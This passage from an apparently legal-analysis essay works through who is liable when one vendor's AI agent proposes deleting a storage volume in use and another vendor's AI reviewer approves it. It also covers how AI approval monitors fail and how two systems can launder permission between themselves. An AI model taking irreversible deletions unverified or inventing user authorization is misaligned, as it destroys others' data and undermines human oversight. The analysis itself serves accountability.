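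Most disputes would probably be about design. *Operational Agency* (2026) calls the risk-utility test the dominant standard for judging AI design choices. Under this test, a court weighs the danger of a design against the costs and benefits of a safer alternative. In the ChatGPT cases that the law firm McGuireWoods (2025) describes, plaintiffs also argue that the product was less safe than ordinary consumers expect. That argument suits a chatbot better than an approver, since few consumers know how software should review a storage command.

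Vendor B might answer that its reviewer catches more dangerous requests than a person would. This would help explain why the company replaced its employee, but it would not settle the design claim, which compares the reviewer with a better one that Vendor B could feasibly have built. Other vendors' products suggest possible improvements, such as Claude Code's check for uncommitted work. OpenAI's reviewer used GPT-5.4 with a low reasoning setting when Trębacz and colleagues described it, and they found that more powerful models were better at recognizing risk and what the user wanted. But a more powerful model would make every review slower or more expensive, so the customer would do better to propose a narrow change, such as checking whether a volume is in use before approving its deletion.

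Suppose such a check costs ten cents, one in 10,000 proposed deletions targets a volume in use, and each of those deletions would cost $1,000,000. The expected loss is $100 per proposed deletion. A check that caught 80% of the mistakes would reduce that loss by $80. Even if mistakes were 100 times rarer, it would save 80 cents per proposed deletion, which is still more than the check costs. With figures anything like these, Vendor B would struggle to defend leaving the check out.

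*Acting with AI* (2026) proposes a stricter standard that would require an agent to describe any irreversible or otherwise high-risk action and get confirmation before taking it. The proposal is based on cooperation between the agent and its user, so a second AI system's approval might not satisfy it. Under that standard, Vendor A's agent could be defective no matter how good Vendor B's reviewer was.

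### What the warnings are worth

OpenAI says Auto-review "should not be treated as a guarantee of security", and Anthropic says auto mode "does not eliminate risk". These statements would defeat a company's claim that the vendor had promised a perfect check. They are a weaker defense against a claim by the company's customer, who probably never read them and did not agree to them. They also show that the vendor foresaw wrong approvals. Under the Restatement (Third) on products liability, a warning does not make up for a dangerous design that the maker could reasonably have made safer.

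A specific warning carries more weight than a bare statement that the reviewer offers no guarantee, because the company can act on it instead of guessing which approvals to trust. Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes production changes personally, so a company that let auto mode approve the deletion of live storage would struggle to show that its reliance was reasonable, and the customer would have a stronger claim against the company. Vendor B would protect itself best by stating, where the company grants permission for deletions, that its reviewer cannot detect whether a volume is in use. A court might give that warning little weight if Vendor B's advertising promised that staff could leave deletions to the reviewer.

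### Would liability discourage checking?

Lord Steyn feared that liability would make classification societies defensive and that they might refuse to survey the ships that most needed it. The same worry applies to AI approvers, perhaps with more force. If liability led vendors to withdraw them, many users would probably skip permission prompts altogether, as some already do, and could end up with no check instead of an imperfect one.

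Lord Lloyd noted that marine salvors, who rescue ships in trouble, had made a similar argument in an earlier case and lost. Lawmakers later capped their liability but left the duty in place. He also saw no evidence that NKK could not afford insurance. Companies that sell AI agents have their own reasons to keep offering approvers. Anthropic says its business customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, and it has stopped charging Claude Code users separately for the classifier. A company that sells only approvers has no agent sales to cover its losses and might leave the market, so the argument against liability is stronger for Vendor B than for OpenAI or Anthropic.

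A cautious AI reviewer also does less harm than a cautious classification society. Owners may sail a cracked ship even if the society refuses to survey it, whereas a volume stays where it is if the reviewer refuses to approve its deletion. The refusal mainly causes delay and extra storage. Liability for carelessness would also not make vendors pay for every wrong approval. A vendor could defend itself by showing that it had tested the reviewer properly and that no reasonable check would have revealed the mistake.

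### If Vendor B's reviewer could have inspected the volume

If the reviewer had read-only access to the volume and approved the deletion without looking, the customer has a strong argument that Vendor B was careless, because the deletion was irreversible and a quick check would have shown the records. Vendor B might cite the EU ruling that certifiers have no general duty to inspect. But the court was interpreting a directive on medical devices, and a surprise visit to a factory takes far more work than reading a usage log. The agent also gave no support for its claim that the volume was unused, which should have been reason enough to look.

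The same facts support a design claim, since the reviewer already had the access that a safer version would need. Vendor B's remaining defences would be that the company did not rely on the reviewer, that deleted data are not physical harm, or that the contract limits what the customer can recover. Its defence on the facts would be stronger if the reviewer had checked the volume and a fault in the company's storage system had made it appear empty.

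### If it could not

The reviewer could not have discovered the records without access to the volume, but it could still have refused to approve the deletion. If Vendor B designed the reviewer to approve irreversible deletions based only on the agent's account, the customer can argue that this design was defective. A safer design would have blocked the request or asked a person at the company, and neither would have required more information.

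Vendor B's responsibility depends heavily on who prevented the reviewer from inspecting storage. If its product never offered a way to do so, Vendor B chose to sell a check on deletions that could not verify the most important fact about them. If the company turned inspection off to save money, after Vendor B had warned that the reviewer should not approve deletions without it, the company would bear most of the fault. Vendor B would still have to explain why its software kept approving deletions without inspection when it could have refused them all.

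## Tracing the approval to someone with authority

The maintenance agent could propose the deletion because an employee had told it to clear unused storage, and the reviewer could approve it because someone at the company had switched the reviewer on. An investigator can trace these permissions back to people who had the authority to grant them. Agency law, the rules on when one person's act counts as another's, is useful for this because it covers unclear instructions and exceeded orders. However, courts developed it for people and companies, and the law generally treats software as a tool, not as a legal agent.

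### Software as an instrument

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) describes agency as a relationship in which a principal and an agent both agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. Both must be legal persons, such as individuals or companies. DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement, explains in *Agency Law in Cyberspace* that a computer program cannot be a legal agent because it cannot hold rights or owe obligations. DeMott compares a program to a typewriter or a fax machine, which is the instrument of whoever uses it, even if it malfunctions unexpectedly.

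An employer is usually not liable for harm that an employee causes while pursuing some purpose of their own, which lawyers call a frolic. DeMott says a malfunctioning program is not like an employee on a frolic. The company therefore can't disown the deletion by arguing that its maintenance agent did something the employee never wanted.

US law on electronic contracts also traces a program's actions to a person. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts without a person reviewing each step, but its official commentary calls the program a tool of the person who uses it. Two such programs can form a contract even if nobody has read the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act also recognizes these contracts if the program's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

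The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a more explicit rule in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries can choose to enact. The parties to a contract can agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they do not, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, and an unexpected result alone does not change this. An optional provision protects a user who could not reasonably have expected the action, if the other party knew or should have known that.

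These contract rules would help decide whether the company had to pay for storage that its agent ordered, but not whether it owes damages for deleting a customer's records. California's AB 316 is more relevant to the question of damages, because it stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

### Mobley v. Workday

A company that supplies software can be a legal agent even though the software cannot. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) describes how Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that screened applicants through Workday's platform. All of them rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers, under federal laws against discrimination based on race, age and disability.

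In 2024 the court rejected Mobley's argument that Workday was an "employment agency", because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court accepted that Workday could be the employers' agent, because they had plausibly delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates.

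The case is still at an early stage on the main question of whether the software discriminated. In May 2025 the judge let Mobley represent applicants aged 40 or over who choose to join the age claim. According to HR Dive, Workday argued in January 2026 that job applicants cannot bring an age claim based only on a practice's unequal effects. Mobley filed a third amended complaint in March 2026, and his request to represent a wider class was still pending when Law360 published *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit*.

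Vendor B also does a job that the company's staff would otherwise do, so the customer could argue that the company delegated the decision to it. The comparison with *Mobley* is limited, because the discrimination laws in that case cover an employer's agents, and no similar statute covers deleted storage. To show that Vendor B was the company's agent, the customer would also need evidence that the company had a right to control how Vendor B did the work. A company that buys a standard reviewer and can only switch it on or off may not have that right.

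### The case for and against the agency analogy

Some scholars would apply agency principles to the AI system itself, partly out of fairness to third parties. Dalley argues in *A Theory of Agency Law* that agency law lets principals act through others but makes sure they bear the consequences. Dalley's theory is about agency in general, but the same reasoning could apply to a company that replaces an employee with software.

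Treating the software like an employee would help the customer most when the company had been careful. An employer has to pay for an employee's negligence at work even if it hired, trained and supervised that employee well. A company that uses a tool with reasonable care is usually not liable in negligence when the tool fails. If the company had tested both AI systems thoroughly and given them sensible limits, the customer might lose because software deleted the records, but could probably recover if an employee had carelessly deleted them.

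Gabison and Xian suggest in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) that AI agents become more like services than products as they grow more autonomous, so a negligence rule combined with employer-style liability may suit them better. They also apply agency law to chains of delegation. A company that carelessly chooses the first AI agent could be liable for negligent selection. If that agent chooses other AI agents, the company's failure is more likely to be negligent supervision. But they acknowledge that an agency relationship requires both sides to agree, and that current AI agents cannot genuinely do so.

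Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, reject applying agency law directly to AI agents because the agents are software, and incentives and penalties designed for people are a poor way to manage them. They would instead use agency law as a list of harms for engineers to prevent, partly by restricting what other software lets an AI agent do. In the storage example, the storage system could block the deletion of any volume that an application had used in the past month, regardless of what the agent or the reviewer concluded.

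The analogy could also hurt the people it is meant to protect. Users may assume that an AI "agent" owes them the loyalty a human agent would. A defendant might try to revive the frolic defence, or argue that the AI system was more like an independent contractor, whose negligence the client usually isn't liable for. Herbosch argues that existing tort law mostly fits AI and needs only targeted changes.

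I find the objections convincing as reasons not to call software a legal agent, but they leave a gap in liability when a company was careful. Legislators could close it directly by making deployers pay for certain losses without proof of carelessness. The gap may not matter in the running example, since the company may have been careless. Agency law is still useful for working out what the people involved had permitted.

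### What the instruction allowed

Under the Restatement, a legal agent has actual authority if the agent reasonably believes, based on the principal's own words or conduct, that the principal wants the action taken. Actual authority includes implied authority for details the principal left open.

Desai and Riedl give the example of a manager who tells an assistant at 3 p.m. to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning. The assistant chooses a $150 courier over services that cost $100 and $75. The manager never mentioned price, but the assistant probably has implied authority to spend the money, because a reasonable person could believe the manager would accept the cost.

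"Clear unused storage" also implies permission to list the volumes and check their usage logs. Whether it covers a particular deletion depends on what the person doing it could reasonably believe. If a technician deleted a volume that turned out to be in use, they would probably have had actual authority if they had checked the logs and found no activity, but a much weaker case if they hadn't checked. Software has no beliefs in the legal sense, so an investigator can instead ask what a reasonable person with the same instruction and information would have understood.

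The agent's login may have let it delete every volume the company owned, but that doesn't mean it had permission to, just as a cleaner with a key to every office doesn't have permission to empty the filing cabinets. The investigator also needs to check the employee's own authority. An employee who was not allowed to order the deletion of customer records could not authorize an AI agent to delete them.

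### Who can rely on apparent authority

A principal can be bound by an act it never permitted if an outsider reasonably believed that the agent had permission and that belief is traceable to something the principal said or did. The Restatement calls this apparent authority.

DeMott illustrates the limits with a case about scrap railcars. Albert Arillotta ordered them from an email address at Recovery Express, a company that shared its office with his business. After his check for $115,757.36 bounced, the seller sued Recovery Express. The court ruled against the seller because an email address shows some connection to a company, but not permission to buy railcars for it. Otherwise, a night watchman with a company email address could make the same contracts as the president.

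Apparent authority offers little help to the customer, who never dealt with the maintenance agent or relied on its permission. It could protect an outside hosting provider that carried out the deletion command. The company gave its agent a login with the power to delete volumes, which gives the provider much more reason to believe the agent was authorized than an email address would.

Vendor A could make a similar argument if the company accused it of exceeding its instructions. By installing the reviewer, the company arguably told Vendor A to treat an approval as the company's consent. This argument is weaker if Vendor A knew that the reviewer saw only a summary from Vendor A's own agent, because Vendor A would then have had little reason to believe that anyone at the company had accepted the risk of deleting live data.

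### Whether an approver can widen the proposer's authority

An approver can give the proposer authority only to the extent that someone with authority has allowed. The Restatement applies this principle to subagents, whom a legal agent appoints to do part of its work. An agent may appoint a subagent only if it has actual or apparent authority to do so, and it is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. In the running example, the company chose both vendors, so neither appointed the other. If the company had instead hired Vendor A to manage its storage and Vendor A had brought in Vendor B, Vendor A might be responsible to the company for Vendor B's work under this rule.

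The effect of the reviewer's approval depends on the job the company gave the reviewer. If that job was only to block bad requests, a deletion had to fall within the employee's instruction and also pass the review. Approving a request outside the instruction would make the deletion technically possible without authorizing it. Auto-review, which OpenAI presents as only a change of reviewer, seems to have this kind of role.

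A company's policy could let its reviewer approve the deletion of any volume smaller than one terabyte that the reviewer judged to be low-risk, even if no employee had asked for the deletion. The reviewer could then permit more than the original instruction did, but the extra permission would come from the person who adopted the policy.

Two AI systems can also make it look as though permission exists when nobody gave it. The agent may write that the user wants the volume deleted, the reviewer may accept this as evidence, and the agent may then cite the approval when it asks for something broader. Repeating this does not expand the authority a person gave at the start. An investigator should look for the user's words or a company policy behind each claim of permission.

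### Accepting the deletion afterwards

A principal can also ratify an unauthorized act by accepting it later. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third, Agency* quotes the Restatement's definition, which gives a ratified act the same effect as if the agent had been authorized. An approver gives permission before the action, so its approval cannot ratify the deletion. Ratification could become an issue if a manager signed off on the agent's work the next morning, or if the company learned of the deletion and kept the savings.

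DeMott explains in *Ratification* that to ratify an agent's act, the principal must know all the material facts and accept that specific act. In one Colorado case, a lawyer settled a client's injury claim for $25,000 without permission and ran off with the money. The client recovered the same amount from a fund for victims of dishonest lawyers. The other driver's insurer argued that the client had ratified the settlement by taking this money, but the court held that this was not clear, because he had signed nothing stating that taking it would ratify the settlement.

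This rule protects people who don't realize they are missing something important, but not those who know facts are missing and go ahead anyway. Chest of Books' *Authorization By Ratification*, an old treatise, describes a person who moves into a property under a lease that someone else signed in that person's name. The occupier can't avoid the rent by claiming not to have known the terms. In the Ninth Circuit case, by contrast, a defendant had not ratified a marketing firm's illegal text messages, because it did not know about the violation and had no information that would have led a reasonable person to investigate.

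Suppose a second AI reviewer checks the previous night's deletions and marks them as accepted after reading a summary. That mark alone can't ratify the deletions, because it is not a decision by a person who knew the facts. A manager who reads "14 unused volumes cleared" and replies "fine" probably has not ratified the deletion of live records either. That could change if the manager knew that the agent sometimes mislabelled volumes and still asked only for summaries. A court might then conclude that the manager had chosen to accept the deletions without knowing the details.

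The company should be careful about this kind of sign-off even when no customer is suing, because if a vendor counts as its legal agent, ratifying the vendor's unauthorized act could release the company's own claims against the vendor. DeMott notes that the law tends to limit this effect, since a principal may ratify an act only to avoid a bigger loss. The company would still be safer finding out what was on the volume before telling Vendor A that the work was acceptable.

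### Whether the company knew

Suppose the maintenance agent's log contained a warning that a billing program had the volume open, but the summary left it out and another system gave permission. A claim for fraud, or under a statute that punishes knowing violations, may then depend on whether the company "knew" that the volume was in use.

Agency law often treats a principal as knowing what its agent knows, if the fact is material to the agent's work. *When Is a Principal Charged with an Agent's Knowledge?* (DeMott, 2003) gives the example of Dora, who is selling a property for Henry. Dora notices small piles of sawdust around a building, a sign of termites, but does not investigate because doing so might delay the sale. The law treats Henry as having "reason to know" about the termites, because Dora had enough information to prompt an inquiry. Without this rule, agents would have an incentive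 to avoid learning things their principals would rather not hear.

The rule starts with what a person knows, so a warning in a software log is not enough. If an engineer whose job included the storage system had read the warning, a court would probably treat the company as knowing about it. The same might be true if the engineer had seen a dashboard full of similar warnings and chosen not to open them. If nobody had looked, the company might not have known, but it could still have been negligent for failing to send the warnings to the reviewer. The customer would not need to prove more than that for a negligence claim.

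*Imputation, the Adverse Interest Exception, and the Curious Case of the Restatement* (Loewenstein, 2013) describes one exception, for knowledge that an agent gains through conduct entirely against the principal's interests. It might cover an engineer who hid the warning to sabotage the company.

Deciding what a company knows is harder when each employee has only part of the information. In 1987 a federal appeals court upheld the Bank of New England's conviction for willfully failing to report currency transactions. As *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm* recounts, the court reasoned that companies divide knowledge among their employees, so a company's knowledge is the total of what its employees know. Covington's *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (2026) says this doctrine appears only sporadically in the case law.

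The D.C. Circuit (2010) refused to combine employees' knowledge in a fraud claim against SAIC, a government contractor. SAIC had promised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission advice free of conflicts of interest, while also working with companies that had a stake in that advice. The trial judge had told the jury to combine what all the employees knew. After the judge tripled the damages and added penalties, SAIC owed about $6.5 million on the fraud claims.

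The appeals court threw out the fraud verdict because the jury could have found SAIC liable even if no single employee knew about both the promise and the conflicts. That would have treated a communication failure as fraud. The court upheld the finding that SAIC had broken its contract. It also said the government could still prove fraud if SAIC's structure had kept the company from learning the truth and the company had acted recklessly or with deliberate ignorance.

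The U.S. Supreme Court faced a related problem in *Staub*, where supervisors had the hostile motive but somebody else made the decision to fire. The Court noted that, under an older Restatement, one agent's malicious state of mind generally should not be combined with another's harmful act, and that federal courts had disagreed on the question. It left the general rule undecided because the supervisors had both the motive and the intention to get Staub fired.

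Combining the contents of two AI systems would make it harder for a company to avoid knowledge by keeping warnings from its approver. But it could make a company look dishonest when its engineers had merely failed to connect two programs. The D.C. Circuit's approach seems better for AI approvals, because the court asks whether people at the company set up the system so that they would not find out. To answer that, a court would need evidence of who decided what the approver could read and what they knew at the time.

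### From the instruction to the deletion

In the running example, each permission has a source at the company, but none clearly covers a volume that was in use.

| Step | Source of the permission | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to the agent | The employee, within the limits of the employee's job | Volumes that a reasonable person would believe were unused |
| Login for the storage system | Whoever set up the agent's access | Technical ability to delete volumes, not permission to delete them all |
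| Reviewer's approval | Whoever switched on the reviewer and adopted its policy | Nothing beyond the instruction, unless the policy allowed more |
| Deletion | The earlier permissions | No new authority |

If the reviewer's only job was to block bad requests, the deletion was probably unauthorized, because a reasonable person would have checked the volume before calling it unused. The company could use this in a contract claim against Vendor A, but not as a defence against the customer, because the company still chose to use both systems on storage that held the customer's records.

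If the company's policy let the reviewer approve any deletion it judged safe, the deletion may have been authorized even though it was a mistake. The investigator should then find the person who adopted that policy and ask why it covered irreversible deletions. Even if that person left Vendor B's default policy unchanged without reading it, the authority still came from the company.

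## Dividing responsibility among several companies

Suppose the customer sues the company, Vendor A and Vendor B, and the court finds that all three were careless. It must then divide the $1,000,000 loss. Most US states use comparative fault, under which a jury assigns each party a percentage of the fault based on how careless it was and how much that carelessness contributed to the loss. Assume the jury assigns 50% to the company, 30% to Vendor A and 20% to Vendor B. A real jury might choose very different figures.

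The jury can also assign part of the fault to the customer. If the customer had agreed to keep its own copy of the records but didn't, the jury might assign it 10% of the fault, and it could then recover at most $900,000. The examples below assume that the customer did nothing wrong.

### Who pays when one company cannot

Under several liability, each company owes only its own share, so the customer has to collect $500,000, $300,000 and $200,000 from three defendants. Under joint and several liability, the customer can collect the whole $1,000,000 from any one of them. If it chooses Vendor B, Vendor B can then bring contribution claims against the other two for their shares. If all three can pay, each ends up paying the same amount under either rule, and the only difference is whether the customer or Vendor B has to collect from the other two.

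The results differ much more if Vendor A is insolvent and pays nothing.

| Rule, with Vendor A insolvent | Company pays | Vendor B pays | Customer's unpaid loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $500,000 | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| Joint and several, with the others splitting Vendor A's share | $714,286 | $285,714 | $0 |
| Joint and several, with Vendor A's share falling on whoever paid the customer (here Vendor B) | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
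| Joint and several only for a party with at least 50% of the fault | $800,000 | $200,000 | $0 |

In the second row, the company and Vendor B split the missing $300,000 in the same 5:2 ratio as their fault. The rule in the last row resembles Iowa law. Texas generally requires a defendant to have more than 50% of the fault before imposing joint and several liability, so there the company would owe only its own half and the customer would lose $300,000. California applies joint and several liability to economic losses whatever each defendant's share of the fault.

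These rules also affect whether adding the reviewer helped the customer. Without Vendor B, and with fault in the same 5:3 ratio, the company would owe $625,000 and Vendor A $375,000. If the company had added the reviewer and Vendor B, a start-up with no insurance, were insolvent, the customer would collect only $800,000 under several liability, because adding the reviewer had shifted $200,000 of the loss to a company that could not pay it. If Vendor A were insolvent instead, the customer would collect $700,000 with the reviewer and $625,000 without it.

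Under joint and several liability, adding the approver's vendor as a liable company can't reduce what the customer collects as long as another liable company can pay. Under several liability, each company owes only its own share, so a deployer that wants its approval step to protect customers should check that the approver's vendor has insurance.

### What the companies' contracts can change

Companies often try to settle these questions in advance with liability caps, which limit how much one party can recover from another, and indemnities, which are promises to reimburse someone for a loss or claim.

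Suppose the company's contract with Vendor B caps Vendor B's liability to the company at $50,000. Under joint and several liability, the company pays the customer $1,000,000 and then seeks contribution. It can recover $300,000 from Vendor A, but if the cap covers contribution claims, it can recover only $50,000 from Vendor B. The company bears the remaining $650,000. If it had also agreed to indemnify Vendor A for claims about the agent's work, it would bear $950,000, although the jury assigned it only half the fault.

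Neither contract limits what the customer can claim from Vendor A or Vendor B, because the customer did not agree to either one. Vendor B still owes the customer $200,000 under several liability, and up to the full $1,000,000 under joint and several liability. The contracts can hurt the customer indirectly if they leave the company with more of the loss than it can afford.

If the customer's own contract caps the company's liability at $50,000, the customer might recover $550,000 under several liability, with $50,000 coming from the company and the rest from the vendors' full shares. Under joint and several liability, the customer could try to collect the remaining losses from the vendors, who would then dispute whether the cap also protects the company from their contribution claims. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves losses caused by its AI agent with the client. Such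 a term may bind the client but not an outsider whose property the agent damages.

Caps also affect how much care a vendor takes. If Vendor B expects most claims to come from the companies that buy its reviewer, a $50,000 cap gives it little financial reason to prevent a $1,000,000 mistake, even if it could do so more cheaply than anyone else.

### California's AB 316

Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since January 2026, a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Each company might otherwise use this argument to reduce its share of responsibility.

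Legislators acted before anyone had won with this argument. The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025) cites only one attempt to use it, which failed in Canada. Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger he could claim a discount after his flight, and the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay $812.02.

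The industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce worried that the bill would exclude any evidence about an AI system, including evidence about who else was at fault. In September 2025, the Senate amended the bill to make clear that defendants can still raise any other affirmative defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and can present evidence about the fault of "any other person or entity". The customer must still prove its whole case, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) pointed out about an earlier version of the bill.

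Vendor A could still argue that a careful agent would have proposed the same deletion, that nobody could have foreseen this kind of loss, or that Vendor B designed its reviewer carelessly. It could not defend itself by saying that its agent decided on its own to call the volume unused. The jury could assign 20% of the fault to Vendor B but not to the reviewer, which is neither a person nor an entity, so no share of the loss is left with the software.

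The statute is less clear when several companies' systems interact. On a plain reading, it stops each defendant from blaming the AI that it developed, modified or used. The company used both systems, so it can't blame either. Vendor A neither developed nor used the reviewer, so it could try to argue that Vendor B's reviewer autonomously caused the loss. That argument would be weak, because a wrong approval is foreseeable and so unlikely to be a superseding cause.

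Under California's comparative fault rule, an injured pedestrian's recovery is reduced for the pedestrian's own fault. Other parties' fault affects how the defendants divide the damages, and reduces what the pedestrian can collect from one defendant only where liability is several. A passage in the California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), the final analysis of the bill, could mislead readers on this point because it describes the pedestrian's recovery as falling in proportion to other parties' fault.

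### The EU Product Liability Directive

Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), some claimants don't have to prove that anyone was careless. The Directive covers products that businesses first supply or use in the EU after 8 December 2026, and it defines software as a product. The only software it excludes is free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) notes that the Directive's introductory text treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer.

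The customer in the running example probably can't claim under the Directive, because only individuals can claim and data used for professional purposes is excluded. A business that lost records worth $1,000,000 would have to rely on other national law. If the volume instead held family photographs and personal files, and their owners' losses came to $1,000,000, the owners could claim for the destroyed data and for the financial losses that followed.

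Those owners would have to show that a product was defective, meaning that it did not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. If a product's "very purpose is to prevent damage", which describes an approver well, the court must take into account any failure to do so. A single wrong approval might not be enough, since the court considers all the circumstances, and a product is not defective merely because a better one exists. The court also considers the foreseeable effects of other products used alongside it, so Vendor B could not ignore the risk of misleading requests from another firm's agent.

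Vendor A and Vendor B would each be liable as a manufacturer if its own product was defective and caused the loss. If Vendor A had built Vendor B's reviewer into its agent, the reviewer would be a component, and Vendor A would be liable for damage that the component caused. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, its importer or authorised representative is liable too. A company that only bought and used the two systems is not liable under these rules, so the owners would have to sue it under other national rules.

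Even so, the company's carelessness would not reduce what the vendors owe, because a third party's contribution to the damage does not lower their liability. The vendors are jointly and severally liable, so either could have to pay the full $1,000,000, even though the company was half at fault in the earlier division. The vendor that paid could then seek repayment from the other vendor, and from the company if national law allows.

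No contract can limit what a manufacturer owes to the injured person, but businesses have more freedom in contracts with each other. A manufacturer that includes a small firm's software in its product can agree not to seek repayment from that firm. A large agent vendor could therefore agree to bear the risk of a start-up's reviewer.

The Directive also makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. Once a claimant has shown that a claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If Vendor B refused to hand over its reviewer's records, or if the reviewer obviously malfunctioned during foreseeable use, the court would presume that the reviewer was defective. If technical complexity still made it excessively difficult to prove a defect or causal link, the court would have to presume it once the claimant showed that it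 was likely. Vendor B could rebut any of these presumptions, and its own records would probably be its best evidence.

Business customers get none of this help. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and an EU lawmaker discuss the gaps this left, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility among the companies that contribute to an AI system. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers have since split over whether to bring such rules back.

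### Provider and deployer under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates how companies build and use AI systems, but it does not set out how they share a customer's loss. The roles it assigns them still matter in a lawsuit, because under the Product Liability Directive a product is presumed defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the damage.

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current definitions of "provider" and "deployer". A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional use. In the running example, Vendor A is the provider of the agent, Vendor B is the provider of the reviewer, and the company is the deployer of both.

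These roles can change depending on who supplies each system and under whose name. If Vendor A commissioned a reviewer from another developer and sold it under its own brand, Vendor A would be the provider of both systems. If the company built its own reviewer and used it under its own name, it would be a provider as well as a deployer, because the Act's definition of a provider includes those who put a system into service for their own use.

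The heaviest duties, including those on logging, apply to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists high-risk uses such as sorting job applications, credit scoring and safety components in critical infrastructure. The list does not include clearing an ordinary company's storage. If the same agent worked on systems that control a power grid, the approver could be a high-risk safety component even if the agent was not, because the approver's purpose is to prevent damage.

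How Vendor B describes its product could also matter. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the definition of a safety component. Under the new wording, which Osborne Clarke reproduces, a component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. The regulation's introductory text says that this does not cover systems intended solely for automation, efficiency or convenience, so a vendor that advertised its approver only as a way to avoid interruptions could argue that it had no safety purpose. But a component also qualifies if its failure endangers people's health and safety or property, so an approver that customers relied on to stop dangerous actions on a power grid could still be a safety component, however it was advertised.

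The same regulation postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards were late. Most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the rules for listed high-risk uses start on 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028. Until the relevant date, a claimant can't point to a breach of those rules.

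### Three options for legislators

In a June 2026 post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Srinivasan argues that AB 316 and the AI Act are poorly suited to systems that combine AI agents from several companies. One agent may choose another while it works, in which case nobody at either company selected the combination. The law on component parts assumes that a manufacturer knows which parts it is combining. Srinivasan suggests that legislators choose between joint and several liability, proportional fault, and a rebuttable presumption that the developer of the orchestrating agent (the one that assigns the work) bears primary responsibility.

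Proportional fault is the fairest of these to Vendor B, which would never pay more than $200,000. But it requires evidence of each company's part in the loss, and the companies hold most of that evidence. If one of them is insolvent, the customer also loses that company's share. A presumption would give the customer a clear first defendant, and that company would have a reason to keep good records because it would need them to shift the blame.

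The presumption is harder to apply to approvals. Vendor A's agent proposed the deletion, but the company connected that agent to the reviewer. The agent did not choose the reviewer or give it work in the usual sense, and the reviewer could have stopped the deletion. Presuming that Vendor A was primarily responsible would make more sense if its agent had picked the reviewer.

Joint and several liability, with contribution claims based on fault, seems better suited to the storage example. It lets the customer recover without working out which system failed, and leaves that argument to the companies that have the logs. Its main drawback is that a small vendor with 20% of the fault could owe the full damages. Insurance or a reallocation rule could reduce this risk, though both would make approvers more expensive.

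### Liability firebreaks

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes settling who is responsible before any loss occurs. The concern is long chains in which a person instructs one agent, which instructs another, until nobody can reasonably expect the person to check what the last agent does. In the paper's framework, each party answers to the one above it for the whole task and can't avoid responsibility by blaming a subcontractor. If A delegates to B, B delegates to C, and C's work harms A, then A claims from B, and B claims from C.

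One proposal is to add liability firebreaks, which are points fixed by contract where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask the human principal for fresh authority. The firebreaks would be stricter for irreversible tasks, such as deleting a database.

An AI agent can't accept liability, so Vendor A would have to accept it. Suppose again that one in 10,000 proposed deletions targets a volume in use, that the reviewer misses 10% of those, and that each miss costs $1,000,000. The expected loss is $10 per proposed deletion, so Vendor A would need to charge at least that much. A company that saved only $3 by deleting an average volume would be better off keeping it. A price like this would alert the company to a risk it might otherwise overlook.

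The promise would be worth little if Vendor A became insolvent, so it needs insurance to back it. It would also protect the company, Vendor A's user, before the customer. The customer could still sue everyone else, because a contract between the two companies can't remove those claims.

The second option would prevent one kind of responsibility laundering. Vendor B's approval would not count as new authority because it doesn't come from the human principal, so the agent would have to ask a person at the company. That person might do no better than Anthropic's testers, so the firebreak would help only if they could find out what was on the volume. Tomašev and colleagues recognize this danger and warn against sending people too many requests.

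### A formula for accountability

Sun (2026), in *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)*, offers a way to calculate each agent's share of accountability from how much authority it received and passed on. The delegation degree, α, runs from 0, where a person keeps full control, to 1, where the agent acts alone. For a chain of k agents, the formula is

wⱼ = α₁α₂…αⱼ(1 − αⱼ₊₁), with wₖ = α₁α₂…αₖ for the last agent.

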